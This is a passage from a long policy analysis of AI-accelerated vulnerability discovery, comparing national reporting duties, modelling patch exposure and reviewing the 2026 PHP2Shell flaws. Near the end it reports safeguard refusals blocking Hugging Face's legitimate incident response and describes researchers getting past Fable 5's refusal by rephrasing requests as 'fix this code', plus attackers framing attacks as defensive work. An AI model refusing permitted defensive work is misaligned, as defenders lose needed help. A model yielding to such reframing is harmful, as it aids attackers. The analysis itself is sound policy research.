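AI could make the second condition much easier to meet. When the Commission adopted these rules in December 2025, it expected that a report would rarely contain enough information to build an exploit. By October 2026, GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's published fixes into working exploits. A fix reveals more than a short description, but a model that can do this probably needs less information from a report than most human attackers did in 2025. National teams may therefore have grounds to hold back many more reports until a patch is ready, and defenders elsewhere in Europe would not know about the attacks until then.

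### The objection to a store of unpatched flaws

In October 2023, while the law was still a draft, a group of security experts asked the EU to reconsider the duty. They wrote in R Street's *Coalition letter urging reconsideration of the vulnerability disclosure requirements* that the duty would "create new threats". The digital-rights group EFF counted 56 experts, from organisations including Google, Panasonic and Citizen Lab.

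Experts' main worry about the EU Cyber Resilience Act was that dozens of government agencies would have a real-time database of software with unpatched flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Could be Exploited for Surveillance, Experts Warn*. Governments could use it for spying, or criminals could steal it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) warned that governments might add the flaws to their "offensive arsenals".

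The final law contains some safeguards. The European Union's *Article 16 Establishment of a single reporting platform* (2024) requires ENISA to protect the platform and report any security incident that affects it. It also calls for strict security protocols for unpatched flaws, whose details should go only to people who need to know them. But neither Article 14 nor Article 16 forbids a government from using a report for its own hacking.

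Europe's narrow trigger, which covers only flaws that attackers are already exploiting, probably protects users more than these safeguards do. The maker of the affected product already knows that each flaw in the European store needs an urgent repair. China's industry ministry receives flaws that nobody else may have found, which are much more useful to a spy. The experts were still right about theft, because a flaw that one careful espionage group is using against a few ministries would become far more dangerous if a criminal gang got hold of the report.

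### Britain

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, which also breaks into foreign networks. In 2018 GCHQ published its Equities Process, the procedure for deciding whether to disclose the flaws it finds. Officials start by presuming that disclosure is in the national interest. A panel of technical experts considers each flaw, and hard cases go to a board and then to a committee chaired by the NCSC's chief executive. Officials review each decision to keep a flaw secret at least once a year.

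In the British process, the chief executive of the defensive side chairs the highest committee. This gives defence a strong voice, but the chief executive works for an organisation that also wants software flaws for spying. In the American process, ten departments and agencies can vote, including some, such as Commerce, that have less reason to want those flaws.

Private researchers in the UK are subject to the Computer Misuse Act of 1990, which makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime even if the person means well. In December 2025 the act still had no defence for research in the public interest, but Dan Jarvis, then the security minister, said the government was looking at creating one. The act also makes it an offence to supply a hacking tool in the belief that someone is likely to use it for a crime, so publishing an exploit carries some risk. As in the United States, a researcher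 can set an AI agent to search a private copy of Linux for flaws without breaking into anything.

Britain's unusual advantage is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested several leading American models before or around their release, often with the safeguards off. These tests let the government warn people early, as the National Cyber Security Centre did after OpenAI's models passed AISI's hardest test.

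Early testing doesn't give British hospitals or banks the model, though. Developers can also withdraw testing access, as Anthropic reportedly did with Mythos 5.1, and Britain would find it hard to compel an American company to hand over an unreleased model.

### Russia's unfinished bill

Russia doesn't appear to have passed a law that sends researchers' flaw reports to its security services, although lawmakers have worked on one. *Russian bill would require researchers to report bugs to the FSB* (Cimpanu, 2025) describes a plan to require anyone who finds a flaw to report it both to the product's maker or the network's owner and to a state system. Three bodies would run the system: the FSB, Russia's main internal intelligence service; the FSB's centre for computer incidents; and FSTEC, a military agency that handles export control and sensitive technology. Researchers who failed to report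 could face criminal charges.

The Russian plan would go further than China's rules, which require only makers to report. Cimpanu compares the two, but he describes China's rules as binding all researchers.

Russian researchers have objected most strongly to a proposed register of their real names. They fear that criminals who obtained it could kidnap them and force them to find flaws, and that foreign governments could arrest them when they travel. The Duma, the lower house of parliament, rejected an earlier bill in July 2025 because it didn't deal properly with flaws in government and critical networks.

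Anton Nemkin, a member of the Duma, said in June 2026 that a revised package was still with the government, according to RIA Novosti's *В Госдуме рассказали о формировании правил для "белых хакеров"* (2026). He said researchers had found almost 14,000 flaws in the systems of Russian companies and state bodies in 2025, but that lawmakers still struggled to define how researchers differ from criminals, since both use much the same tools. There has been no sign since that the package became law, and the government may have changed the reporting duty that Cimpanu described.

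The Russian state has begun organising searches for software flaws before the law is in place. In August, Vedomosti's *Поставщиков «Гостеха» включат в эксперимент по поиску уязвимостей* (2026) reported that private companies could volunteer for a state experiment in finding flaws. In November, the digital ministry proposed using AI to search Russian software for them (Antipov, 2026, *Импортозаместились, но не обезопасились. Минцифры предлагает натравить нейросети на российский софт*).

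### The duties compared

| | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Does the recipient also attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | A maker learns of a flaw in its product | Two days | The industry ministry (MIIT) | Not known to, but an intelligence office can see a database that should contain its reports |
| EU | A maker learns that attackers are using a flaw in its product | 24 hours, 72 hours, then 14 days after a remedy | A national response team and ENISA | ENISA doesn't; national teams differ in their ties to intelligence services |
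| United States | None (reports are voluntary) | None | Gold Eagle, if the finder chooses | The Treasury and CISA don't, but their partner, the Department of War, does |
| Britain | None (reports are voluntary) | None | The NCSC, if the finder chooses | The NCSC defends, but its parent, GCHQ, also attacks |
| Russia (planned in 2025, not law) | Anyone finds a flaw | Not public | A system run by the FSB, its incident centre and FSTEC | Yes, the FSB does |

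In most of these places, then, the body that receives reports is part of, or works with, an organization that carries out cyberattacks. The countries differ more in which flaws they can make people report. The American and British governments depend on people who find flaws to share them voluntarily, while the Chinese government can require product makers to report flaws that no attacker has yet used.

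### One flaw and three offices

China's deadline may also conflict with American export law. *US-China Tech*, an analysis by the law firm Linklaters, explains that the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on cybersecurity exports in May 2022. Linklaters interprets the rules as requiring a company to get a licence before it shares details of a flaw with a Chinese organisation linked to the government. A licence usually takes weeks, which is longer than the two days China allows makers.

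Microsoft told the department the requirement was so complex that it would "chill collaboration" on security. The department refused to remove or change it, citing national security and foreign policy.

The conflict may be smaller than Linklaters suggests, because the American controls on technology for intrusion tools exempt vulnerability disclosure. The exemption covers reports to those responsible for fixing a flaw or coordinating the fix. A company could argue that MIIT is such a coordinator, but an American official could reply that MIIT shares its reports with bodies linked to hackers. The company would reduce its legal risk by sending only a description of the flaw, which is all that China's rules require, and withholding any working exploit.

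Suppose a company based in Seattle sells the same router worldwide and has its main European office in Munich and a subsidiary in Shanghai. On Monday morning, an AI agent in Seattle finds a serious flaw in the router. An engineer confirms the flaw, and no attacker seems to know about it.

The company doesn't have to report the flaw to anyone in the United States or the EU. In China, any duty to report depends on what the subsidiary knows. Linklaters thinks the Chinese rules bind the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign groups but don't seem to apply to companies registered abroad. If the Seattle office sends the details to the Shanghai subsidiary on Monday, the subsidiary has to report them to MIIT by Wednesday, and the Seattle office's lawyers may worry that the company has passed the flaw to the Chinese government without a licence.

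The company could avoid the conflict by not telling its Shanghai office about the flaw until a patch is ready. But then the Shanghai engineers couldn't help with the repair, and the plan fails if all three offices share a bug database. It also fails if a Shanghai engineer finds the flaw. The two-day period then starts immediately, though the American rule is less of a problem, because Chinese staff who report their own discovery might not be exporting anything from the United States.

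Suppose the company's staff in Shanghai learned of the flaw on Monday and reported it on Wednesday. At 10 a.m. on Thursday, the company confirms that someone has used the flaw to attack a hospital in Lyon. The company must send European authorities an early warning by 10 a.m. on Friday and a fuller report by 10 a.m. on Sunday. If it makes its security decisions in Seattle, it reports in the EU country where it has the most staff, in this case Germany. The German team then tells its French counterpart, unless it has grounds to wait, such as a patch due within 72 hours.

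MIIT would have learned of the flaw about two days before any European authority, even though the victim was French. The US government might not have heard about it at all.

The company might prefer to skip the Chinese report, because the ordinary maximum fine is about $74,000, while breaking American export law can lead to criminal prosecution. But if it has a large business in China, it would also have to consider how MIIT punished Alibaba Cloud.

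### Countries without a frontier developer

Most countries have no company that builds the strongest AI models. According to figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for developing and running such models. Most other countries therefore depend on decisions in Washington and Beijing.

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, defenders in allied countries also lost access, without warning and usually with no remedy under their contracts. Buying access through a large cloud company didn't help, because the American order applied to the developer. France's president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might be "switched off overnight". Attackers could still use open-weight models and commercial accounts, so a country could lose the best models for its own defence while its enemies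 kept using models that were nearly as good.

Woodward and Rogoyski don't think most countries can solve this by training their own frontier models. The cost of the final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and projections for late 2027 are $1 billion to $3 billion per model. They consider three cheaper options, each with serious weaknesses.

One option for allies is to negotiate guarantees of access to American models, as countries do for energy and defence supplies. The United States would publish its criteria for cutting off a model, consult allies beforehand and exempt their cyber defenders. But allies would have to trust the US government to keep its word. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States, because Washington could deny it GPS in a crisis. Guarantees may also come with conditions. The United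 Arab Emirates, for instance, had to limit its cooperation with China.

A country can also run models on computers within its borders, for tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A foreign government then can't switch the service off, but the chips are usually still American. The models may also be behind the frontier, since American developers rarely share the weights of their best ones. An older model can sort alerts or review code well enough, but it may not be enough against an attacker with a newer one.

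Countries that run a model at home usually use the third option, open-weight models. A government can't recall weights that another country has already stored, but it can restrict the next version. China might do so if someone used a Chinese model against Chinese interests. In July, the United States was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, Nvidia and others opposed the limits, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Anyone can remove an open model's safeguards, and its origins may raise security questions. Hardware is another obstacle, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3.

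Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model Woodward and Rogoyski considered when they wrote in August. Open-weight models have since improved, so this option now looks better for defenders, though attackers can download the same models.

Britain is pursuing several of these options. The government has committed £2 billion to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030, and British firms are building a national open-weight model on the Isambard-AI supercomputer. But Isambard-AI draws only about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining problem is mainly diplomatic, because it can't buy a guarantee that American models will stay available.

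They advise using at least two suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, and keeping an open-weight model in reserve on local machines. A Chinese supplier would be a hard choice for a British power company because of the risk of spying, but a locally run Chinese model need not send any data to China. They also recommend regularly testing the switch to the reserve model, so that losing access would slow defenders but not stop their work.

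The June shutdown was short and is only one case. Most successful break-ins still rely on basic failures such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Woodward and Rogoyski think that, for a country with little money, a pound spent fixing these failures in critical systems almost certainly buys more protection today than a pound spent training a model.

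## When does finding flaws first make defenders safer?

Finding a flaw first makes defenders safer if they can repair most of the affected machines before attackers can exploit it. AI has sped up finding flaws more than repairing machines, and attackers have become faster too.

Someone still has to check each discovery and write a patch, and the owner of every affected machine has to install it. In June 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits assigned dozens of engineers to Patch the Planet, OpenAI's programme for finding and repairing flaws in open-source software. In the first week they found hundreds of bugs and submitted 64 code changes across 19 projects, according to the firm's *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). OpenAI says security engineers check findings before passing them on, but a project's maintainers still have to decide whether a change is safe.

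There are often very few of these maintainers. By some estimates the programming language PHP runs more than 70% of websites, yet a small group of volunteers and contractors sorts its security reports. Daubois (2026) writes in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that the team gives no verdict on a report until a member has read it and tried to reproduce it.

By Anthropic's count, makers had patched 97 of the roughly 1,596 flaws it had reported to them as of May 2026, or about 6%. Many of the reports were only weeks old, so the low share doesn't mean that makers were ignoring them. Patches also create work for everyone who has to install them, and Microsoft expected the number it releases each month to keep growing, according to Luta Security.

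### A simple model of exposure

The model below is an illustration with made-up numbers, not a forecast. It helps to show which delays matter.

Count the days from the moment defenders find a flaw. The maker releases a patch on day p, and from then on the number of unpatched systems halves every h days. A rival begins attacking on day a, which is the earliest of three dates:

- day g, when the rival finds the flaw independently
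- day p + d, when the rival has turned the patch into an exploit, which takes d days
- day r, when the rival learns of the flaw from a report that somebody made about it

If a is before p, no patch exists yet and the share of systems still exposed is 1. Otherwise the share is 2^(−(a − p)/h).

Suppose the patch takes 60 days to produce and the number of unpatched systems then halves every 30 days. The rival finds the flaw on day 200, when its models catch up, a delay about equal to the six-to-seven-month gap between the best closed and open models. Defenders therefore have 140 days to install the patch. The number of unpatched systems halves 4.67 times in that period, so 4% of systems are still exposed when the attacks begin. The other rows of the table change one assumption at a time.

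| Assumption | Attacks begin | Share still exposed |
|---|---|---|
| The rival must find the flaw itself | Day 200 | 4% |
| The rival can turn the patch into an exploit in 5 days | Day 65 | 89% |
| As above, but unpatched systems halve every 3 days | Day 65 | 31% |
| A report reaches the rival on day 2 | Day 2 | 100% |

Once the rival can exploit a patch in five days, a longer lead in AI models stops helping. If the lead, g, were 400 instead of 200, the share would still be 89%. Writing the patch sooner doesn't change the share either, because the rival's five days start when the patch comes out. To do better, defenders have to install patches faster or make them harder to reverse-engineer. Neither helps if a report reaches the rival on day 2, because the patch won't come out for another 58 days.

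Even so, defenders are usually better off looking for flaws first. If they hadn't looked, the rival would have found the flaw on day 200, with every system exposed and nobody working on a patch. If they find it early and the rival exploits patches quickly, attacks start on day 65, but only 4% of systems are still exposed by day 200. The exception is a flaw that nobody else would have found for many years, because publishing a patch means that anyone who doesn't install it is in danger much sooner.

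The model simplifies the real world in several ways. Nobody may attack an exposed system, and its owner may have other protection, such as a firewall rule that blocks the exploit. The model includes only one rival, but there are many in practice, so the first attack will tend to come sooner. It also assumes that every patch works and that owners keep installing it at a steady rate, though the last few percent may never install it. A rival whose AI model is 200 days behind may find a particular flaw in less time than that by using a bigger budget or a better prompt. The rival may also have known about the flaw before the defenders did.

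### How long the delays are

The time it takes to patch a flaw varies widely. The Linux maintainers took nine days to patch Copy Fail, while PHP's maintainers needed nearly twelve weeks for two harder flaws in 2026.

Organisations are often slow to install fixes even when attackers are known to be using a flaw. WWT's *Fifty-five days is a long time in cybersecurity* quotes figures showing that in 2025 organisations fully fixed 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. With a half-life of h = 43 days, the model's first case leaves 10% exposed rather than 4%. The real half-life is probably longer, because a 43-day median is hard to reconcile with only 26% of flaws being fully fixed unless the median covers only completed fixes.

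Attackers need much less time than that. Hido Cohen of the security firm Dream told Axios in July that his team had seen an attacker build a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed. After nine hours, 99% of systems are still exposed if the number exposed halves every 30 days, and 92% are if it halves every three days. Nine hours is one striking case rather than an average, but the exploits GLM-5.3 built cheaply from Firefox's published fixes also suggest that assuming five days favors defenders.

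Attackers often don't have to wait for a patch. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*, cited in Internetua's *ШІ змінює правила кібербезпеки* (2026), reports that exploitation began an average of seven days before the patch. With that average, the model's exposed share is 100%. But the average covers only exploited flaws, and attackers never use most flaws. A few flaws exploited secretly for months before a patch could also make the average gap much longer.

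Independent discovery used to be fairly slow. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart of RAND studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders found about 5.7% of the flaws they exploited each year. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris looked at more than 4,300 flaws in software such as Chrome and Android and put the rate at 15–20% within a year. The difference may come from the samples, since someone who stockpiles exploits has reason to prefer flaws that are hard to find.

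If a maker took 60 days to patch a flaw, the chance that somebody else would find it in the meantime was about 1% at the RAND rate and under 4% at 20% a year. Both studies predate AI agents that can search the same code with similar models, and the current rate may be far higher. Nobody seems to have measured it on a comparable scale.

The last quantity, r, depends on who receives a report and what they do with it. China's two-day deadline gives r = 2 only if the industry ministry passes the report straight to a hacking team, and nobody has shown that it does. But a slower route may still be fast enough for an attack. If the report reaches attackers in 30 days and the patch takes 60, every system is still exposed when the report arrives. A leak from a security firm or a voluntary channel such as Gold Eagle would have the same effect.

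### The PHP flaws of 2026

Two flaws in PHP, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a web server without a password. They tested most of these delays between August and October 2026.

The underlying fault was old. *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities*, by Calif, the security firm that found one of the flaws, begins in 2004, when the researcher Stefan Esser discovered that attackers could exploit PHP's limit on memory use. In 2020 someone reported a related but seemingly harmless bug, in which PHP failed to clean up temporary files when it ran out of memory. An outside audit found the same bug in 2024, but nobody proved that an attacker could exploit it, so it wasn't fixed.

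The PHP Foundation, which pays some of the language's developers, later blamed the delay on difficult technical trade-offs and a shortage of specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Bitsight Finds China Patched Fewer PHP Hosts Than the U.S.* (2026). So defenders had found the problem at least twice without becoming safer. They lacked both people with time to fix it and a working exploit to show how serious it was.

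At the end of July, OpenAI invited Calif to join Patch the Planet. Calif didn't expect to find anything critical, because it believed every AI lab had already searched PHP thoroughly. But its researchers knew Esser's work and used it to decide what to ask OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By 1 August they had a way to take over sites that run WordPress, the popular publishing software. They then found two better variants, which worked reliably against the most common PHP setups.

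The security firm Wiz also discovered and reported both flaws independently, according to OpenAI. Chainguard, a software security firm, found overlapping flaws by telling a frontier model little more than to look for critical flaws in PHP, its chief executive said in InfoQ's *全网恐慌48小时，拯救互联网的却是一个“无名之辈”*. That makes at least three teams with overlapping findings in under twelve weeks. PHP is an unusually attractive target, so this rate of rediscovery isn't typical, but it is far higher than a few percent a year.

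The maintainers, OpenAI, Wiz and others spent about two months preparing patches and trying to keep the flaws secret. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, calls much of this a model of cooperation that broke down at the last moment. The maintainers planned to release the patches on Thursday 22 October. Rumours began that Monday, and by Tuesday a video of Chainguard's demonstration attack was circulating. The video contained no technical details, but the maintainers brought the release forward to Wednesday.

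They had good reason to hurry. Chainguard's chief executive said that merely knowing PHP had a serious flaw was enough for his firm to find it, and he expected people to be able to build exploits within hours without being told where to look. If he's right, the flaw's existence has to stay secret as well as its details, which is much harder when dozens of organisations are preparing for a patch.

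An Amazon decoy server recorded an attempt to exploit the flaw on 17 October, four days before the patch and three days before the leaked video spread, so the video can't explain it. The attempt came from an address that belonged to an anonymity service. The attacker may have found the flaw independently or heard about it from someone involved in the response. Counting from Calif's discovery on 1 August, the first known attempt came on day 77 and the patch on day 81, so in the model every system was exposed.

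Attacks multiplied once the flaws were public. InfoQ reported that the internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before publication, tens of thousands within 45 minutes of it, and hundreds of thousands within two hours. The count reached millions by the next day. Governments in Europe and elsewhere took websites offline as a precaution, which disrupted banking, airline, rail and tax services from Tokyo to Helsinki, according to *Millions of hacking attempts as companies, governments rush to patch PHP flaws* (2026).

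Most of these attempts seem to have failed. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* that two days after the patch, nobody had confirmed a successful break-in. By then researchers had bypassed a standard protection that hides where a program's code and data are in memory, so the flaws were becoming easier to exploit. CISA confirmed exploitation on 26 October, but the mass break-ins many people feared hadn't happened, according to Alspach (2026) in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, described a more serious report from 28 October that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and that hackers linked to China had breached a network connected to the US government.

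In *PHP vulnerabilities*, Lee (2026) counts the episode as a victory for the defenders. That is reasonable if the alternative was a criminal group finding the flaws first, with no patch in preparation and no one watching for attacks. The flaws had been there for years, and models good enough to find them were spreading. But the victory was narrow, because the defenders had an eleven-week lead and lost it four days before they could use it.

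### Why did China patch more slowly?

A week after the patch, most of the exposed servers were still running old code. The security firm Bitsight rescanned 9.47 million machines on which it had previously seen vulnerable versions of PHP. The table gives the shares EconoTimes reported and the half-life each would imply in the model.

| Machines | Patched after one week | Implied half-life of unpatched systems |
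|---|---|---|
| On PHP versions that still get official updates | 68.6% | 4 days |
| All machines rescanned | 33.5% | 12 days |
| In the United States | 26.2% | 16 days |
| On older PHP versions | 6.4% | 73 days |
| In China | 3.8% | 125 days |

The half-lives are rough estimates, and probably too short for the groups that patched quickly. The first week was an emergency with worldwide news coverage, and the owners who didn't patch then are likely to be slower.

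Internetua attributes figures very similar to Bitsight's to another firm, Censys, which tracks about 14 million potentially vulnerable services. After a week, over a quarter of those in the United States had the patch, compared with 4% in China. If Censys and Bitsight counted separately, the gap is unlikely to be a quirk of one firm's scanner. The figures are close enough, though, that one set could be a garbled version of the other.

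One possible cause is the age of the software. The PHP project released patches only for versions 8.2 to 8.5, and Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that versions 8.1 and earlier get no official release. If nearly all the Chinese machines ran old versions, Bitsight's figures would predict a patch rate of about 6.4%, so old software could account for as much as 20 of the 22 percentage points between the two countries. It can't account for the whole gap, because China's rate was lower than the average for old versions alone.

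How servers are maintained probably matters too. Bitsight found faster updates where a hosting company manages PHP for its customers. A country where more small businesses run their own servers, or where more servers have been forgotten, would patch more slowly whatever its laws.

Some of the gap may not be real. Many Linux vendors add security fixes to an old version of PHP without changing its main version number, so a scanner that relies on that number will count a patched machine as vulnerable. Operators can also block the attack with a firewall rule and patch later. A scan from outside can't easily detect either protection.

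The Chinese authorities openly urged organisations to act immediately, according to CNA's *Governments race to patch flaws in PHP* (2026). China's 2021 rules also require network operators to repair flaws in their systems, and they don't delay installing a published patch. Bitsight's figures don't establish a cause. The United States was also below the overall rate of 33.5%, so some other countries must have done considerably better than both it and China.

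### OpenAI's five-stage plan

On the day of the PHP patch, OpenAI proposed a procedure for the next flaw of this kind. It already had a general policy for reporting flaws in other people's software, which it introduced in OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025). The new plan is for critical flaws that affect many products at once. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes five stages:

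1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a patch. They also set frontier models to look for ways round the patch and for similar flaws nearby.
2. Organisations that need time to protect others get a head start. A Linux distributor might adapt the patch to an older version, and a security company might write firewall rules.
3. Governments join. For PHP these included several White House offices, CISA and international partners.
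4. Once the patch and the plan are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the release, the group publishes guidance and helps people install the patch.

The maintainers make the final decision about who hears about a flaw early. They consider whether an organisation protects other people, how long it needs to prepare and whether it can keep a secret. Each participant gets only the information it needs, which may be a few signs of an attack to look for or a complete exploit.

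The most useful part of the plan is the head start in stage two. If an attacker needs only nine hours to exploit a patch, hardly anyone can install it in time, but a large hosting company that has prepared for weeks can protect millions of sites at once. In the model, this is like a sharp drop in exposure on day p, before the halving begins.

The drawback is the risk of a leak. Suppose each organisation independently has a 1% chance of leaking. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one leak is 39%, and with 200 it is 87%. The PHP case shows that even a small leak can do damage. Under OpenAI's plan, the group would reconsider its timetable after a leak, an attack, a revealing public patch or a long delay in the repair. Releasing the patch earlier limits the damage, but some defenders will not be ready.

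Stage three carries some of the same risk as a compulsory report, but the maintainers can decide whom to tell and when. They could wait until the patch is nearly finished, which would leave an intelligence service less time to use the flaw.

The PHP response also took two months of work by several large companies and a group of overstretched maintainers. OpenAI says it has already found several other significant flaws and expects such findings to "increase sharply in the coming months". A procedure this elaborate can work for a handful of flaws a year, but not for the 948 that OpenAI's agents found in Linux.

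OpenAI has asked for advice on hard questions such as how long to keep a flaw private and what to do about old versions that no longer get updates. It also asks whether governments or operators who have lost the password to a machine they own or manage should use a flaw to break in and patch it. Its long-term idea is a permanent scan of the whole internet that either warns the owners of vulnerable sites or repairs the sites. Repairing a stranger's server without permission would conflict with the US anti-hacking law.

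### Hospitals, small firms and old equipment

Averages hide the defenders who benefit least from an early discovery. If a cloud company halved its number of unpatched machines every three days and a group of hospitals did so every 90, then 30 days after a patch, about 0.1% of the cloud company's machines would still be exposed, compared with 79% of the hospitals'.

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call such organisations "trailing-edge". These organisations depend on old software, have few security staff and struggle to install patches quickly. This can result from inertia, but it can also be a sensible choice. If attackers don't think a small firm is worth their time, it can spend little on security and usually suffer no harm.

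Murphy and Stone argue that AI makes that choice much riskier because it lowers the cost of one more attack. Suppose a criminal has a 5% chance of extracting $20,000 from a small clinic. The attempt is worth $1,000 on average, so it isn't worthwhile if it takes $10,000 of a skilled hacker's time. If it costs $50, it becomes worthwhile, even though the clinic is no richer or weaker than before. Fifty dollars is roughly the computing cost of the fastest takeover of a hardened test network by one of OpenAI's models in December.

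They also argue that because AI lets attackers build exploits earlier, a trailing-edge firm that finally patches as fast as today's best defenders may still be too slow. It would have to patch faster than those defenders do now or use software that is harder to exploit. Both cost money, and such firms lag partly because they have little to spend on security.

The PHP figures support at least part of this. The day before the patch, about 79% of the internet-facing PHP services whose version was visible ran one that no longer gets updates, according to Modat's *Leaked Critical PHP Vulnerabilities (CVE-2026-109618 & CVE-2026-109619)* (2026). Their owners couldn't install the official patch, so they had to move to a newer version, which can break an old website, or find a supplier who had adapted the fix for their version. For many, that supplier is a single volunteer, Ondřej Surý, who packages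 PHP for a large share of the world's servers in his spare time.

Some owners don't know their systems are vulnerable. The EU's computer emergency team warned that many commercial products use PHP internally, so a company with no PHP website could still be vulnerable. Attackers compromised firewalls in October. A small firm is unlikely to know which programming language its firewall uses, and it usually has to wait for the manufacturer to supply an update. Hospitals have the same difficulty with scanners and other medical devices, which may stay in use long after the manufacturer stops supporting them.

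A better model wouldn't help these organisations much, because finding flaws isn't what holds them back. A hospital with no one to install the patches it already receives has little use for a longer list of flaws. It would gain more from an outside company that keeps its systems up to date, which fits Bitsight's finding about managed hosting. The hospital can replace a machine that will never get another patch, or cut it off from the internet.

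## Does the less constrained side gain the advantage?

Neither the United States nor China is clearly less constrained. Both leave their own agencies largely free to attack, and most of their rules bind companies and researchers, who do much of the defending. The table lists the main constraints, with Europe's reporting duty for comparison. Nobody has measured their effects, so the last column is only a judgement.

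| Constraint | Binds | Exempts | Mainly slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's two-day reporting duty | Makers of products | Finders whose own products don't contain the flaw | Neither, and it may help state attackers |
| China's limits on publishing and sharing flaws | Finders | The authorities, who may publish flaws themselves | Both: criminals get fewer ready-made exploits, and foreign defenders get fewer warnings |
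| US anti-hacking statute | Private people and companies | Authorised intelligence and police work | Both: it deters some criminals and some honest testers |
| US Vulnerabilities Equities Process | US agencies | Private finders, and flaws covered by some agreements | Attack, slightly |
| US export directive of June 2026 (withdrawn) | Anthropic | Other developers and all open-weight models | Defence more than attack |
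| US review of new models | Developers that volunteer | Open-weight models, reportedly | Both, for a month or more |
| Developers' own access limits and safeguards | Ordinary customers | Approved organisations | Both |
| EU reporting duty | Makers whose products attackers are exploiting | Finders | Neither, by much |

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process comes closest to restraining an agency's attacks, but it only takes away individual flaws. If the board votes to disclose a Windows flaw, the NSA can still break in through another flaw or an old one the target never patched. China has published no comparable procedure.

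Domestic rules also do little to stop foreign hackers. A China-linked group called Vapor Panda used a set of AI agents named ARTEX to target more than 200 organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026). Investigators confirmed that attackers had broken into nine of them and remained active afterwards. American limits on American models protect these organisations only if the limits leave such a group with worse tools.

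### Does compulsory reporting give China an edge?

Nicole Perlroth, a former *New York Times* reporter who has studied the market for cyber weapons, thinks the less constrained side has gained the advantage. According to Internetua, she told the writer Chang Che that China had used its authoritarianism and the 2021 rules to its benefit and had taken an incredible step forward. She says Chinese hackers used far more zero-days after the rules came in, though the increase doesn't show where they got them.

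Perlroth also gives a good reason to think the edge is shrinking. She asks why a government would pay millions of dollars for a flaw it can find with a model for $450. If flaws can be found for that little, a law that delivers them for free saves an agency less than it used to. The partners of the Ministry of State Security's database must supply at least 1,955 flaws a year. An agency could find that many for about $880,000 at $450 each, or for $2.5 million at the $1,279 that OpenAI's agents spent on each Linux exploit. Flaws in phones and other well-guarded products surely cost more, but a major intelligence service on either side can afford sums like these.

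Reports remain useful for closed-source products because the maker can search its own source code, while an outside agency often has only the finished program. Chinese routers and cameras in foreign networks are an example. An agency already using a flaw also learns from a report that the maker knows about it, and that the agency should hurry.

Open societies can match some of this without a law. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, told officials about the cryptographic weaknesses. But companies that would rather keep quiet may not do the same.

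American agencies had their own reason to hoard flaws. Under an approach they called NOBUS, for "nobody but us", they could leave a flaw unpatched if they thought only the United States could find and use it. Che thinks China adopted the same strategy and that AI is now ruining it, because other people's models keep finding the same flaws. Perlroth calls this the death of NOBUS. She may be right about popular open-source code such as PHP, but there is much less evidence for obscure industrial equipment.

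### Do American limits help China?

After the June directive, a group of security leaders led by Alex Stamos wrote an open letter asking the government to lift it. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security firm Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that restricting advanced AI "creates a massive imbalance at the worst possible time". He added that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not".

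In July, OpenAI's test models got into Hugging Face's live systems. To investigate, Hugging Face's staff needed an AI model to analyse real attack commands and exploit code. The American models they tried first refused, because the providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish launching an attack from responding to one, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 instead, and complained that "the attacker was bound by no usage policy".

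This is good evidence that safeguards can hamper defenders in an emergency, but weaker evidence that the limits help China, because the obstacle was the developers' own filters and Hugging Face did its work with a model that anyone can run privately. Soni and Singh explain that developers hesitate to loosen the filters because attackers in recent breaches had tricked models by presenting the attacks as defensive work.

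Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who has read the researchers' paper, objects to the evidence that reportedly prompted the June directive. The researchers gave Anthropic's models open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems. The researchers then asked the models to "fix this code" and, in several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that test the patches. Moussouris writes on Luta Security's site that defenders need to make this kind of request.

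Defenders need scripts that show a patch works, but such a script usually has to trigger the flaw on the unpatched version, which is also an attacker's first step. The demonstration therefore shows some risk, though probably too little to justify cutting off every foreign user.

Some critics worry more about losing customers to China than about hackers. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that countries which fear an American cut-off may turn to Chinese AI. Kerry (2026) points out in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* that the Trump administration had itself been promoting exports of American AI. A switch to Chinese AI would help Chinese companies commercially, but it would help Chinese spies much less if the customers ran the models on their own machines.

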